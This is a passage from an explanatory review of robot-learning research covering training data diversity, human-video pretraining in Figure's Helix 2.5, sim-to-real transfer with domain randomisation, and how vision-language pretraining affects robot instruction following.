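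Only about 400 hours of the training data came from the kind of mobile robot used in the tests. To find out what each of the other sources contributed, the researchers left them out one at a time. In the out-of-distribution test, the robot had to put named objects into a drawer, including kinds of object that were not in the training data.

| Training data | Success, in-distribution test | Success, out-of-distribution test |
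|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 82% | 74% |
| Without the older data from various robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without stationary robots in many other places | 57% | 31% |

The two tests used different tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The most valuable data came from stationary robots, which differ from the tested ones but worked in many other places. Without this data, the robot followed instructions only 33% of the time in the out-of-distribution test. Web data made almost no difference in the in-distribution test but a difference of 20 percentage points in the out-of-distribution test.

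This fits the results of Lin and colleagues, but leaving out a source makes the dataset smaller as well as less varied, so either change might have caused the drop.

### Diversity and quality in π0.7

A year later, Ai and colleagues separated the effect of data diversity from that of data quantity. They trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of the robot data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random 20%, so both versions had the same amount of data. They tested them on some of the short tasks for which nobody had collected data, such as scooping rice. On every task, the version without the diverse data did clearly worse than both the full model and the version without the random 20%.

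Training on varied tasks therefore appears to help with new tasks, much as training in varied places helps with new places. A less general explanation is that the most diverse fifth of the data may simply contain more tasks that closely resemble the new ones, as scooping coffee or sugar resembles scooping rice. Ai and colleagues concede that a dataset this large is hard to divide cleanly by diversity.

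A second experiment examined demonstration quality. Robotics researchers often discard clumsy demonstrations, which wastes recordings they have paid for. Ai and colleagues ranked their operators' recordings of folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and fold quality, then made four datasets: the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80%, and everything. They trained two models from scratch on each dataset, one with π0.7's usual labels in its prompts and one without.

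Without labels, more data could make the model worse, because the added recordings were worse on average, but with labels the model kept improving up to the full dataset. The labelled model can learn from a slow, untidy fold how a shirt moves when someone pulls it, without learning to fold that way. This suggests that part of the apparent shortage of good robot data is a shortage of labels. However, people have to score recordings and mark mistakes to produce the labels, and the comparison covers only one kind of task.

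Even with all the data and labels, π0.7 succeeded 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot, whereas its success rate on familiar tasks was often above 90%.

### Learning chores from human video

Human video offers far more variety than any robot fleet has recorded so far. Figure's Helix 2.5 is the largest published test of how much such video helps robots in unfamiliar homes. In September 2026, Figure's chief executive announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area (Adcock, 2026) and linked to its write-up, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*.

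A humanoid robot did three chores in the homes. The rules, as Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports them, were strict:

- In the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute per toy.
- It had three minutes to fold each towel so that the four corners met to within an inch.
- To make a bed, it had to bring the pillows and both top corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and leave the duvet smooth. It had a minute for each pillow and each side.

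A run counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore without a person intervening for safety. Figure set the scoring rules in advance and, for each chore, used one unchanged version of the model in all 30 homes.

The model pretrained on Index succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%). Levi reports a success rate of 8.3% for the model without this pretraining, while most other accounts report 9%. If that model also had 420 attempts, it succeeded in 35 to 38 of them, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

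*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from Tencent's technology desk (腾讯科技), reports that the two models Figure compared differed only in their pretraining. They had the same architecture, training settings and task-specific data, and were tested from the same starting conditions. Both had already trained on tidying, folding and bed-making, but in other places and with other toys, towels and bedding, so "zero-shot" here refers to new places and objects, not new tasks.

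The controlled comparison is a good test of whether pretraining on human behaviour is better than none, but it cannot show whether it is better than pretraining on the web images and text behind π0.5 and the earlier Helix 02. Lin and colleagues' network also failed almost completely when it started from random weights, because it had no earlier training on photographs. Some of the rise from 9% to 56% may likewise come from learning to interpret images. Figure also compares Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy trained on data from the places where it was tested, and reports that Helix 2.5 had similar success with half as much task-specific data, although the two differ in more than their pretraining.

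Figure also reports that none of the three chores makes up more than 1.90% of the Index pretraining data. At the claimed rate of 35 minutes of video a second, 1.9% of a single day's video is about 960 hours, so the pretraining data may still include many examples of people folding towels.

All these numbers come from Figure, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not been independently peer reviewed. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

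### What the new scaling laws predict

Figure also claims a scaling law for human video. It pretrained four models on nested subsets of Index, the largest eight times the size of the smallest, and kept the model size and later training the same. Each doubling of the data lowered the model's error in predicting the robot's next action by a predictable amount. Figure used the models trained on less data to forecast the error of the one trained on the most, to within 0.54% of the range of errors across all four.

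NVIDIA found a similar pattern in its EgoScale project. Validation loss, a measure of error on held-out recordings, fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the amount of human data (R² = 0.9983, where 1 is a perfect fit), so each doubling of the data removed about the same amount of error. The trend must eventually stop, because some variation in the data is inherently unpredictable.

Neither curve is a forecast of success in people's homes, because both plot prediction error. Lin and colleagues also measured prediction error and found that it often failed to track performance on the physical robot. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation, rollouts got worse as prediction error fell. NVIDIA's evidence is stronger than Figure's because the robot's average task score also rose with the amount of human data. Figure's two experiments show that pretraining raises success and that more pretraining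 lowers prediction error, but neither measures how much the next doubling of pretraining would raise success.

### Whether data alone will suffice

Figure is betting that this gap will close, and has committed $3.5 billion to computing power for Helix, according to Tencent's technology desk. Adcock ended the launch video with "It's time to scale up". Two well-known roboticists expect this approach to disappoint, for different reasons.

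Goldberg's objection is about the amount of data. He proposes using conventional engineering to build robots that are good enough to sell, then letting them collect data while they earn money. If the data gap is taken literally to mean that robots need 100,000 years of experience before they can do anything general, it is hard to reconcile with π0.5. Physical Intelligence had 400 hours of data from its mobile robots and made up much of the shortfall with data from other robots and the web. Figure's rate of collection, if accurate, also makes 100,000 years a large amount of data to collect but not an absurd one.

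His argument is much stronger on reliability. Helix 2.5 fails at 44% of its chores. If Lin and colleagues' law held far beyond their data, raising the score on the simple mouse task alone from 0.99 to 0.999 would take roughly 100,000 pairs of places and objects. Pooling data across tasks may reduce that number, as π0.5 suggests, but nobody has shown a robot policy reaching that level in unfamiliar homes through data alone. In a warehouse, conventional engineering can reduce the variety the robot encounters, which costs much less than collecting data in 100,000 places.

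Rodney Brooks objects that the data are of the wrong kind. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, which videos of people do not capture, and that roboticists have no established way of recording touch as they do for images and sound. If he is right, even far more video would not make robots dexterous.

Helix 2.5 is evidence against the strongest version of Brooks's claim that robots need touch data, because training on video without touch readings greatly improved its performance on tasks involving grasping and cloth. π0.7 is stronger evidence against the claim, because it peels vegetables, folds shirts and makes espresso with only camera images and joint positions as input. Vision can evidently replace touch in more tasks than one might expect.

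But the Helix chores tolerate large errors. Gripping a towel far too hard doesn't damage it, its corners can be an inch off, and a dropped toy can be picked up again. The robots in the π0.7 tests have simple two-finger grippers, whereas Brooks is writing about humanoids with hands that are supposed to match ours. None of these experiments includes finding a key in a pocket or doing up a small button by feel, the tasks on which he and Figure would make different predictions.

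## Transfer from simulation to physical robots

A simulator supplies robot commands and the forces that result from them, both of which human video lacks. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that OpenAI generated about two years of simulated experience an hour to train a robot hand. But simulated forces are only as accurate as the simulator's physics, and a policy may learn to depend on the simulator's mistakes. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) calls the differences between simulation and the physical world the *reality gap*.

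### The parts of the reality gap

A policy that learned to lift a mug in simulation meets at least five differences on a physical robot:

- Images. Simulated surfaces look too clean, and light falls on them differently. Engineers render scenes more realistically, or vary colours, textures and lighting at random. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a network on simulated images to estimate a cube's orientation. Without random variation, its error was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, which is about as bad as guessing. With variation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.
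- Contact and friction. OpenAI's simulator treated every body as rigid, whereas a rubber fingertip flattens where it presses on an object. Engineers vary friction and mass at random, and give the object small random pushes to stand in for effects that the simulator leaves out.
- Motors. Tendons move the joints of the physical hand, but the 2018 simulator turned the joints directly. Real joints also have backlash, the slack that a motor takes up before anything moves. Engineers measure the robot, adjust the simulator to match, and then vary motor strength around the measured value.
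- Delay. In a basic simulator, a command takes effect at once. Andrychowicz and colleagues added delays, as Physical Intelligence later did for π0.7.
- Sensor noise. Andrychowicz and colleagues added one random error that stayed the same for a whole run, like that of a badly calibrated camera, and another that changed at every step.

They left out sensors whose errors they could not simulate. The touch sensors in the hand's fingertips measure fluid pressure, which also changes with temperature and air pressure, so the policy never received their readings. Simulation is therefore not an easy source of the touch data that Brooks considers essential.

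### Random textures

Tobin and colleagues tested domain randomisation on images alone. They trained a network to locate one of eight geometric shapes on a table from a single camera image. Every surface in the training images had random colours or patterns that were not meant to look real. The lights also varied, up to ten irrelevant objects lay on the table, and the camera's position varied within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 centimetres.

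On 480 real photographs, the network located the shapes with an average error of about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. A robot then used its estimates to pick up the right shape in 38 of 40 attempts, some of them in heavy clutter. Accuracy dropped sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 textures, and leaving irrelevant objects out of training raised the average error on cluttered tables from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres.

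In the experiment, the network output a position and standard planning software moved the arm. The experiment therefore did not test learned motion, and errors in simulated friction, motors or delay could not affect what the network learned.

### Randomising the physics of a block

Andrychowicz and colleagues applied the same idea to physics. Their five-fingered hand had to turn a block in its palm to a requested orientation. At the start of each simulated run, software drew new values for the quantities below and kept them fixed throughout.

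| Quantity | Random change |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | × 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Mass of the block and of the hand's parts | × 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Friction | × 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Damping in the joints | × 0.3 to 3 |
| Motor gain: how hard a motor pushes for a given distance from its target | × 0.75 to 1.5 |
| Limits of each joint | typically shifted by about 0.15 radians (9°) |
| Gravity, in each direction | typically shifted by about 0.4 m/s² |

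A simple pinch shows how much a policy has to cope with. If two fingers hold a block of mass *m* from the sides, friction has to carry its weight, so each finger must press with a force of at least

$$N = \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where μ is the coefficient of friction and *g* the strength of gravity. For the lightest block with the highest friction, the necessary force is 0.5/1.3, or 0.38 times the normal one. For the heaviest and most slippery block it is 1.5/0.7, or 2.14 times. The policy commands joint angles, not forces, so it presses harder by aiming further past the block's surface. With the weakest motor and the worst block, the policy must aim 11 times as far beyond the block's surface as with the strongest motor and the easiest block.

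To turn a block, the fingers have to let it roll and slide, so a policy cannot always squeeze hard enough for the worst case, as it could if it only had to hold the block. Instead, it can infer the block's properties during the run. A single snapshot of the fingertips and the block does not reveal the block's weight, so Andrychowicz and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Such a policy can adapt during use even though its parameters no longer change.

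Akkaya and colleagues found evidence of this in a later policy that handles a Rubik's cube. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds on average and later flips took about 4. Wiping the policy's memory halfway through slowed the flips again. They also trained a small network to tell from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy began near chance and passed 80% within seconds. For the cube's mass, accuracy reached only 50 to 60%. The policy evidently did not estimate everything that varied, and it may have handled the cube in a way that worked for most weights.

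### Fitting the simulator first

Wider randomisation ranges slow learning, as Akkaya and colleagues found when they trained policies from scratch with fixed ranges. Engineers therefore begin with *system identification*, sending the same commands to the physical and simulated robots and adjusting the simulator until the movements match. When OpenAI's researchers did this for a robot hand, they found that the two outer joints of a finger bent together in simulation but one after the other in reality. They added simulated tendons and pulleys, then tuned the remaining settings.

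Randomisation then covers the remaining errors. *GOTT* (2026), a study of several robot hands, fits the stiffness and damping of each hand's motors to the hardware, then varies stiffness between half and twice the fitted value and object mass by a factor of six. *Beyond Binary* (2026), in which a hand inserts a peg into a hole, varies the peg's mass only between 30 and 40 grams. A narrow range is reasonable for one known peg, but a policy meant to pick up any object needs a wide one.

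Choosing dozens of ranges by hand is slow, so Akkaya and colleagues automated it. Training starts with each quantity fixed at its fitted value. Periodically, the software sets one quantity to the edge of its range and tests the policy there, widening the range if the policy does well and narrowing it if it does badly. *DextrAH-RGB* (2024) used this method for grasping. Its range for an object's mass grew from a single value to between half and three times that value.

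### The Rubik's cube hand

OpenAI used automatic domain randomization to train its best-known robot policy on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. In 2019, the policy used a robot hand to manipulate a physical Rubik's cube, which it had never done in training. A conventional program worked out the moves, and the policy only had to carry them out.

In each trial, the hand tried to apply the same sequence of 26 face rotations and 17 flips to a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a cube scrambled that way. The best policy completed at least half of the sequence in six of ten trials and all of it in two. It relied on a motion-capture system to track the fingertips and on sensors inside the cube to measure how far each face had turned. When the face angles came from cameras instead, the policy completed at least half of the sequence in two trials and all of it in none.

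These results showed that a policy could learn to handle very complicated contact from a simulator that modelled it only roughly, but it was far from reliable. Akkaya and colleagues also compared automatic and hand-chosen ranges on the simpler block task, training both policies for the same time. In simulation, both managed more than 40 rotations in a row out of a possible 50. On the physical hand, the policy trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 rotations and the one trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7. These averages are rough because each comes from ten trials, but a high score in simulation did not guarantee transfer.

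### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

In January 2026, Figure presented Helix 02, a humanoid system whose balance controller, System 0, was trained entirely in simulation. System 0 is a network of 10 million parameters, much smaller than a VLA, that takes in joint positions and body motion and outputs motor commands 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it to imitate over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments with extensive domain randomisation. The company reports that System 0 transfers directly to physical robots and replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

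Figure makes no such claim for the network that directs the hands. There are several likely reasons why balance is easier to transfer:

- System 0 receives no images, so the visual part of the gap disappears.
- Most of the physics that matters is that of the robot's own body. Engineers can weigh and measure it once, and every robot of that model is nearly the same. A hand has to deal with objects whose weight and friction nobody has measured.
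- A walking robot's main contacts are between its soles and a floor, which is usually hard and flat. Objects have all sorts of shapes, and some of them bend or spill.
- A foot that lands two centimetres off is still on the floor, and the next step can correct the error. A finger two centimetres off misses the handle of the mug.

These advantages shrink on ice, mud or loose gravel, and when the robot carries something, because the load affects its balance. In Figure's main demonstration, the robot walked around a kitchen for four minutes while emptying and filling a dishwasher, so System 0 had to handle some changes in load. But Figure does not report the number of trials or the rate of falls, and it did not test why balance transferred.

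### Simulated training for a VLA

A VLA that handles objects depends heavily on images, so it cannot avoid the visual part of the gap. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined which kinds of randomisation help such a model most. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA whose language model has 7 billion parameters, on 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five two-armed tasks. They then ran more than 10,000 trials on a physical robot with one camera. They call this zero-shot because all the training data for these tasks came from simulation.

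Five factors varied in training:

- the textures of the wall and table
- the lighting
- irrelevant objects on the table, or *distractors*
- the camera's position, by up to 1 centimetre
- the table's height, by up to 3 centimetres either way

The physical tests varied the background, lighting, distractors, objects and positions. Based on the published counts, each training method had 1,560 rollouts across the five tasks. The table gives success rates on the physical robot, in percent.

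| What varied in training | Average of five tasks | Stacking two bowls | Hitting a block with a hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Distractors | 8.4 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| Lighting | 12.9 | 31.5 | 4.6 |
| Background | 15.4 | 40.4 | 2.7 |
| Camera position | 20.8 | 42.3 | 4.6 |
| Table height | 26.6 | 49.6 | 6.5 |
| Table height, camera position and background | 34.2 | 60.0 | 8.5 |
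| All five | 37.8 | 63.1 | 11.5 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that variation in space matters more than variation in appearance. One probable reason is that a real table and camera are never exactly where the simulator puts them, and a policy trained on only one geometry will miss by the difference. Changing the table height also changes how the arm has to move, so the demonstrations contain more varied motions, while changing the wallpaper leaves the motions the same. However, the ranking depends on the ranges of variation used. No common scale equates 3 centimetres of table height with a certain change in lighting, and other ranges might have produced a different order.

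Moving the camera at every time step instead of once per run also raised average success from 20.8% to 26.7%, and changing the background at every step raised it from 15.4% to 21.0%. Changing the lighting more often made hardly any difference.

More realistic images also helped. With all five factors varied, the average success rate was 15.2% with basic rendering, 30.2% with ray tracing, which follows the paths of light through the scene, and 37.8% with higher-quality ray tracing. The last improvement was 7.6 percentage points on average and 18 points for placing a cup, though Jin and colleagues describe it as marginal.

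Inaccurate physics in the simulator reduced transfer less than one might expect. One version of the simulator cut gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 m/s² and friction from 0.5 to 0.001, and made objects bouncier. Policies trained there still succeeded in 30.1% of physical rollouts on average. Success with the hammer fell from 11.5% to 2.7%, and picking up two bottles fell from 23.8% to 11.9%, but stacking bowls lost only 4 percentage points. These policies learned by copying recorded joint positions, which may not change much when the physics does. The result may not apply to policies that learn by trial and error in a simulator, because they can exploit false physics directly. The study also did not randomise friction, mass, motors or delay, so its results cannot be used to rank these against the visual and spatial factors.

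Combining randomisation with *reinforcement learning*, in which a policy makes its own attempts and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely, gave the highest success rate. Without any randomisation, reinforcement learning raised average success on the physical robot from 5.6% to 33.4%, slightly below the 37.8% reached by copying demonstrations with all five factors varied. Adding randomisation raised this to 42.8%, so more than half of the rollouts still failed. The improvement from reinforcement learning fits the theory of compounding error, since a policy that practises also trains on the states its own mistakes lead to.

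### Mixing simulated and real data

Engineers who can record even a few real demonstrations need not rely on simulation alone. In *co-training*, a policy learns from both kinds of data at once by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

where each 𝓛 is the behaviour cloning loss on one dataset and α is the share of training examples that come from simulation. *HyperSim* (2026) uses the same formula with α just below 1, and treats α = 1 as the zero-shot case.

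In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025), Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, three with a robot arm in a kitchen and three with a humanoid at a table. They recorded 50 real demonstrations per task for the arm and 20 for the humanoid. They also built simulated versions of the tasks, using the same kinds of objects and furniture but not exact copies. Software cut a few human demonstrations recorded in simulation into segments, shifted the segments to fit new object positions and rejoined them, which produced 10,000 demonstrations per task for the arm and 1,000 for the humanoid.

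With real data alone, the policies succeeded 45.3% of the time on average. Adding the matched simulations raised this to about 81%, and also adding older simulated data made for other tasks raised it to 83.2%. Much of the gain came from one task, closing a cabinet door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Across the other five tasks, the average rose from 52% to 80%. Adding only the older simulated data to the real data also improved results on all six tasks.

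Simulation also supplied variety that the real recordings lacked. Adding simulated data raised the humanoid's success at moving unfamiliar cups and other objects from 10% to 80%. When the researchers removed all real demonstrations with the object in the middle of the workspace, a policy trained with simulated data still succeeded there every time, while a policy trained without it succeeded 43% of the time.

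With 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations of moving a cup, the best α was 99%. An even split would show the policy each real demonstration about 50 times as often as each simulated one, so it would probably memorise the real ones. But at 99.5% and above, the real data had too little influence, and success fell from 95% to as low as 60%. The camera's viewpoint also mattered, as it did for Jin and colleagues. Success on the cup task fell from 95% to 70% when the simulated viewpoint did not match the real one, but a rough match was good enough.

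Most of these tasks involved picking something up and putting it down. Maddukuri and colleagues did not test precise insertion, and they note that cloth and liquids remain hard to simulate. Much of housework involves handling cloth or liquids, so co-training may help least with some of the chores people want robots to do.

### What a successful transfer shows

A policy's success on a physical robot does not show that the simulator it was trained in is accurate, because randomisation is meant to make policies work even when the simulator is inaccurate. Tobin and colleagues' network learned from simulated scenes that did not look like any real room, and some of Jin and colleagues' policies worked after training in simulations with almost no gravity.

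A simulator's accuracy on one task is also weak evidence of its accuracy on another. When all five factors were varied, Jin and colleagues' policy for stacking bowls succeeded in 65% of simulated tests and 63% of physical ones. For the hammer, the figures were 49% and 11.5%. The simulated and physical tests were not identical, so some difference is to be expected, but testing only the bowls would have given a badly wrong estimate for the hammer.

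The same policy may perform much worse even on the same type of hand. OpenAI's 2018 policy averaged 18.8 block rotations in a row on the physical hand, but 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues ran it again after modifying the equipment.

A successful transfer does not show which variations the policy can handle. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) describes a robot hand that turns a cube. The training software drew random values for the cube's friction and mass but then overwrote them, so the policy trained with only one value of each. The researchers disclosed this "rather than claim a robustness we did not train for". They had also adjusted a few settings on the physical hand. The policy's success with that cube is therefore no evidence that it could turn a heavier or more slippery one. A simulator meant to replace physical tests needs to be compared with the hardware for each robot and kind of task.

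## What language and image pretraining contributes to robot control

A vision-language-action model starts as a vision-language model, trained on far more pictures of mugs, sponges and espresso machines than any robot dataset contains, but without motor commands. Training on robot demonstrations then changes the same parameters that hold what the model learned from the web. Some of that knowledge may help the robot, but the new training may also erase some of it.

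### RT-2's evidence

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained two existing VLMs, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, on demonstrations that 13 robots had recorded over 17 months in an office kitchen. They also included the VLMs' original web data in the training, a method they call co-fine-tuning. They then ran about 6,000 rollouts.

On tasks from the robot data, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, an earlier 35-million-parameter policy trained on the same demonstrations. With new objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded about twice as often. The difference was largest for instructions that used ideas absent from the robot data, such as moving a can to "the person with glasses", moving an apple to the number 3, or following a command in Spanish. On these instructions, the best version of RT-2 succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1.

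RT-2 was also much larger than RT-1, with up to 55 billion parameters, so size could explain part of the gain. Brohan and colleagues therefore trained a 5-billion-parameter version from random weights, and it did very poorly. This is weaker evidence for language and image pretraining than it seems, because a network of that size probably needs some kind of pretraining before it can learn much from demonstrations in one kitchen. Comparing the two VLMs gives better evidence. The smaller PaLM-E version did better than the PaLI-X version on instructions that required arithmetic, which Brohan and colleagues attribute to PaLM-E's pretraining data. Both versions used the same robot data, so a difference in what the VLMs had learned in pretraining probably changed what the robot did.

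Brohan and colleagues state that web data gave RT-2 no new motions, only new uses for the motions in its demonstrations. For example, RT-2 could move a can to a picture of Taylor Swift because it had learned to move cans from demonstrations and to recognise her from web data.

### Reaching for the right object without finishing the task

A single success rate cannot show whether a robot chose the wrong object or chose the right one and dropped it. To separate these failures, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, built INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks. Most resemble "put the carrot on the plate", with one thing changed. The object may be missing from the fine-tuning data, such as an industrial tool, or the pairing may be odd, such as a carrot on a sponge. Other versions reword the instruction or add irrelevant objects. Each policy ran each task 72 times,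 using three random seeds for each of 24 starting arrangements.

Fang and colleagues recorded whether the gripper ever came close to the correct object (which they call "intention"), whether it grasped the object, and whether it finished the task. The table gives averages in percent. π0 is Physical Intelligence's first VLA, from 2024.

| Policy | Reached the object | Grasped it | Finished the task |
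|---|---|---|---|
| π0's design, trained from the VLM on one robot dataset | 89.5 | 66.7 | 48.9 |
| π0, with broad robot training before that dataset | 84.5 | 54.4 | 30.4 |
| Magma, a VLA that also trains on images and text | 85.4 | 46.5 | 21.6 |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6 | 41.3 | 21.5 |
| Octo Base, which does not start from a VLM | 41.5 | 14.1 | 2.4 |

The policies with a VLM usually reached the right object but usually failed to complete the task. Fang and colleagues call this the intention-action gap and conclude that a VLM helps a robot identify in general terms what to do but does not give it the skill to do it.

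However, much of the gap has little to do with novelty. On the original, unmodified tasks, π0 with broad robot training reached the object in 99% of runs but completed the task in 47.6%. When the objects to pick up were unfamiliar, it completed 49.3%. The policies generally grasped a Coke can, which was absent from the fine-tuning data, more often than a carrot, which was common in it. An object's shape seems to matter more than whether the robot has encountered it before.

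The intention measure is also lenient because many scenes contain only the object to be moved and its destination, so a policy can reach the right object without using the instruction much. Fang and colleagues made this harder by placing a toy bunny beside the carrot and asking for the "rabbit's favorite vegetables". Across tasks that combined an indirect description with distracting objects, π0 with broad robot training reached the right object in 38.9% of runs, compared with 89.5% when the description was indirect but the table was uncluttered. An orange beside a carton of orange juice misled every policy.

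Rewording an instruction affected how the robot moved as well as which object it chose. After Fang and colleagues trained π0 on paraphrased instructions, unfamiliar verbs no longer stopped it from reaching the right object, which it did in 98.6% of runs with either familiar or unfamiliar verbs. Unfamiliar verbs still reduced its success rate from 56.6% to 45.1%, although the required motion was the same.

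### Scenes that allow several tasks

In MESA, another simulated benchmark, the robot cannot work out its task from the image alone. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, put several familiar objects and destinations into each scene, so that the robot could complete any of several tasks. They trained single-arm policies on 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks and two-armed ones on 6,833 demonstrations of 57. Besides familiar tasks, they have four sets of tests, each with a different change:

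- Position. The single arm has to reach for objects on the other half of the table. The two-armed robot has to use the other arm, or hand an object over in the opposite direction.
- Instance, such as a bowl that differs from the bowls in training.
- Category, meaning a kind of object that never appeared in training.
- Composition, in which familiar steps form a new task.

If S is the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the requested task and D the share in which it completes a different one, the *language-following rate* is

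$$L = \frac{S}{S + D}$$

It ignores rollouts in which the robot completes nothing, since these could be failures of understanding or of movement.

Averaged over the five test sets, policies built on a VLM had language-following rates of 57 to 75% with one arm and 52 to 73% with two. A diffusion policy that started from random weights had rates of 14% with one arm and 27% with two. This supports the view that VLM pretraining helps a robot follow instructions, but the gap is only a rough measure of how much, because the diffusion policy also has a different design and completed almost no tasks with one arm. On new compositions it succeeded in about 3 of 1,000 rollouts.

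The results from two-armed robots show the limits of the VLM's knowledge. All figures in the table are percentages, and the shares of wrong tasks are calculated from the published success and language-following rates.

| Policy | Right task, familiar | Wrong task, familiar | L, familiar | Right task, new category | Wrong task, new category | L, new category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, no VLM | 13 | 24 | 35 | 6 | 31 | 16 |
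| PaliGemma with π0's action expert | 44 | 8 | 85 | 11 | 25 | 30 |
| π0 | 46 | 17 | 73 | 11 | 39 | 21 |
| π0.5 | 69 | 5 | 93 | 19 | 46 | 29 |
| GR00T-N1.6, from NVIDIA | 47 | 7 | 88 | 26 | 21 | 56 |

With new categories, π0.5 still completed some task in 65% of rollouts, compared with 74% on familiar tasks. It could still move objects, but it mostly moved the wrong ones. These were often easier for it because each scene also contained objects from its training. This is nearly the reverse of the intention-action gap, probably because INT-ACT's simpler scenes offer fewer wrong choices.

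The objects themselves were recognisable. GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose language model that directed the robot without action training, had a language-following rate of 79.5% on the same tests.

Random variation is too small to explain these results. Each fine-tuned policy had 50 rollouts per task, or 850 across the 17 two-armed tasks with new categories. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a rate estimated from a limited number of trials, is about 23–29% for GR00T's success rate and 16–21% for π0.5's. This calculation treats all rollouts as independent, but rollouts of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so a different choice of 17 tasks could move the rates outside these ranges.

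Recording more objects did not solve the problem when Wilcox and colleagues added demonstrations of 736 further single-arm tasks, which used the same verbs with other objects. On new categories, π0's success fell from 11.6% to 8.7%, while the change for π0.5 was not statistically significant. However, they kept the number of training steps fixed, so the policies had less practice on each original demonstration.

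### Damage to the VLM during robot training

The policies in the second and third rows of the table use the same VLM, PaliGemma, and the same architecture. The main difference is that π0 had first trained on a large collection of robot data. On familiar tasks, π0 completed a task more often, but nearly all the extra completions were of the wrong task. INT-ACT similarly found that π0 did worse with broad robot training than without it. With MESA's single arm, however, broad robot training raised average success from 22.8% to 31.7% and left language following almost unchanged. So broad robot training can make a policy follow instructions less closely, but it doesn't always.

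*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism. Training changes each parameter in the direction that reduces the model's error, and the *gradient* gives that direction. In π0, the action expert takes the internal activations of the VLM (the backbone) as input, so gradients from errors in the predicted motion flow back into the backbone. The action expert starts with random parameters, so its early gradients carry little information about what the backbone should represent, but they still change it.

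The obvious remedy is to freeze the backbone and train only the action expert. When Driess and colleagues did this, the policy scored 0%, which they explain by the lack of robot data in VLM pretraining. Their own method, *knowledge insulation*, lets the backbone learn about robots from a different signal:

1. The backbone learns to predict robot actions as tokens, with the same kind of loss that it uses for text.
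2. The action expert reads the backbone's activations and learns to produce continuous motion, but none of its gradients pass into the backbone.
3. Images and text from outside robotics stay in the training mix.

The block sits in the attention layers, where the two networks exchange information. The action expert's output there is

$$E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a$$

V_b and V_a are the values that the backbone and the action expert contribute, and the weights P set how much each counts. The stop-gradient operation sg leaves its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero, so training treats V_b as a constant. The same operation applies to the backbone's keys, from which the layer calculates P_ab. The robot still uses the fast action expert for control.

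When told to put a spoon in a bin, π0 picked up a piece of trash instead, while the insulated policy did as instructed. π0 also needed 7.5 times as many training steps to clear a table about as well. A third policy, π0-FAST, outputs tokens and has no action expert. It followed instructions well, which fits the claim that the action expert's gradients cause the damage, but it took twice as long to clear the table. In tests with the public DROID dataset, the insulated policy scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45. Each score has an uncertainty of 0.09, so these tests don't show which policy is better.

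In several tests, keeping non-robot data in the training mix was enough for good language following even without blocking gradients, and it mattered most when the robot had to handle new objects. The earlier RT-2 also generalised better when its web data stayed in training.

MESA partly contradicts the result on freezing. GR00T-N1.6 has a frozen backbone, yet it handled new categories on the two-armed robot better than any other fine-tuned policy. Freezing may work for some backbones and not for others. GR00T-N1.6's backbone comes from Cosmos, a family of models that NVIDIA develops for robots and vehicles, and may already represent what a policy needs, whereas Driess and colleagues used PaliGemma, a general VLM.

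All these experiments measure damage through the robot's behaviour. Fang and colleagues questioned PaliGemma about the objects and instructions in some of their tasks before action training, and it showed considerable understanding. They did not repeat the questions afterwards, so it is unclear whether the knowledge had gone or the policy had stopped using it. Magma's results suggest that keeping the knowledge isn't enough. Magma was trained on images and text alongside actions to preserve its ability to answer questions, yet it finished only 21.6% of the INT-ACT tasks, though its lack of fine-tuning on that dataset may account for part of the shortfall. None of these studies tests whether robot data can improve a VLM at anything other than controlling robots, such as judging from a photograph whether a stack of plates will fall.

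### Instructions that contradict the training data

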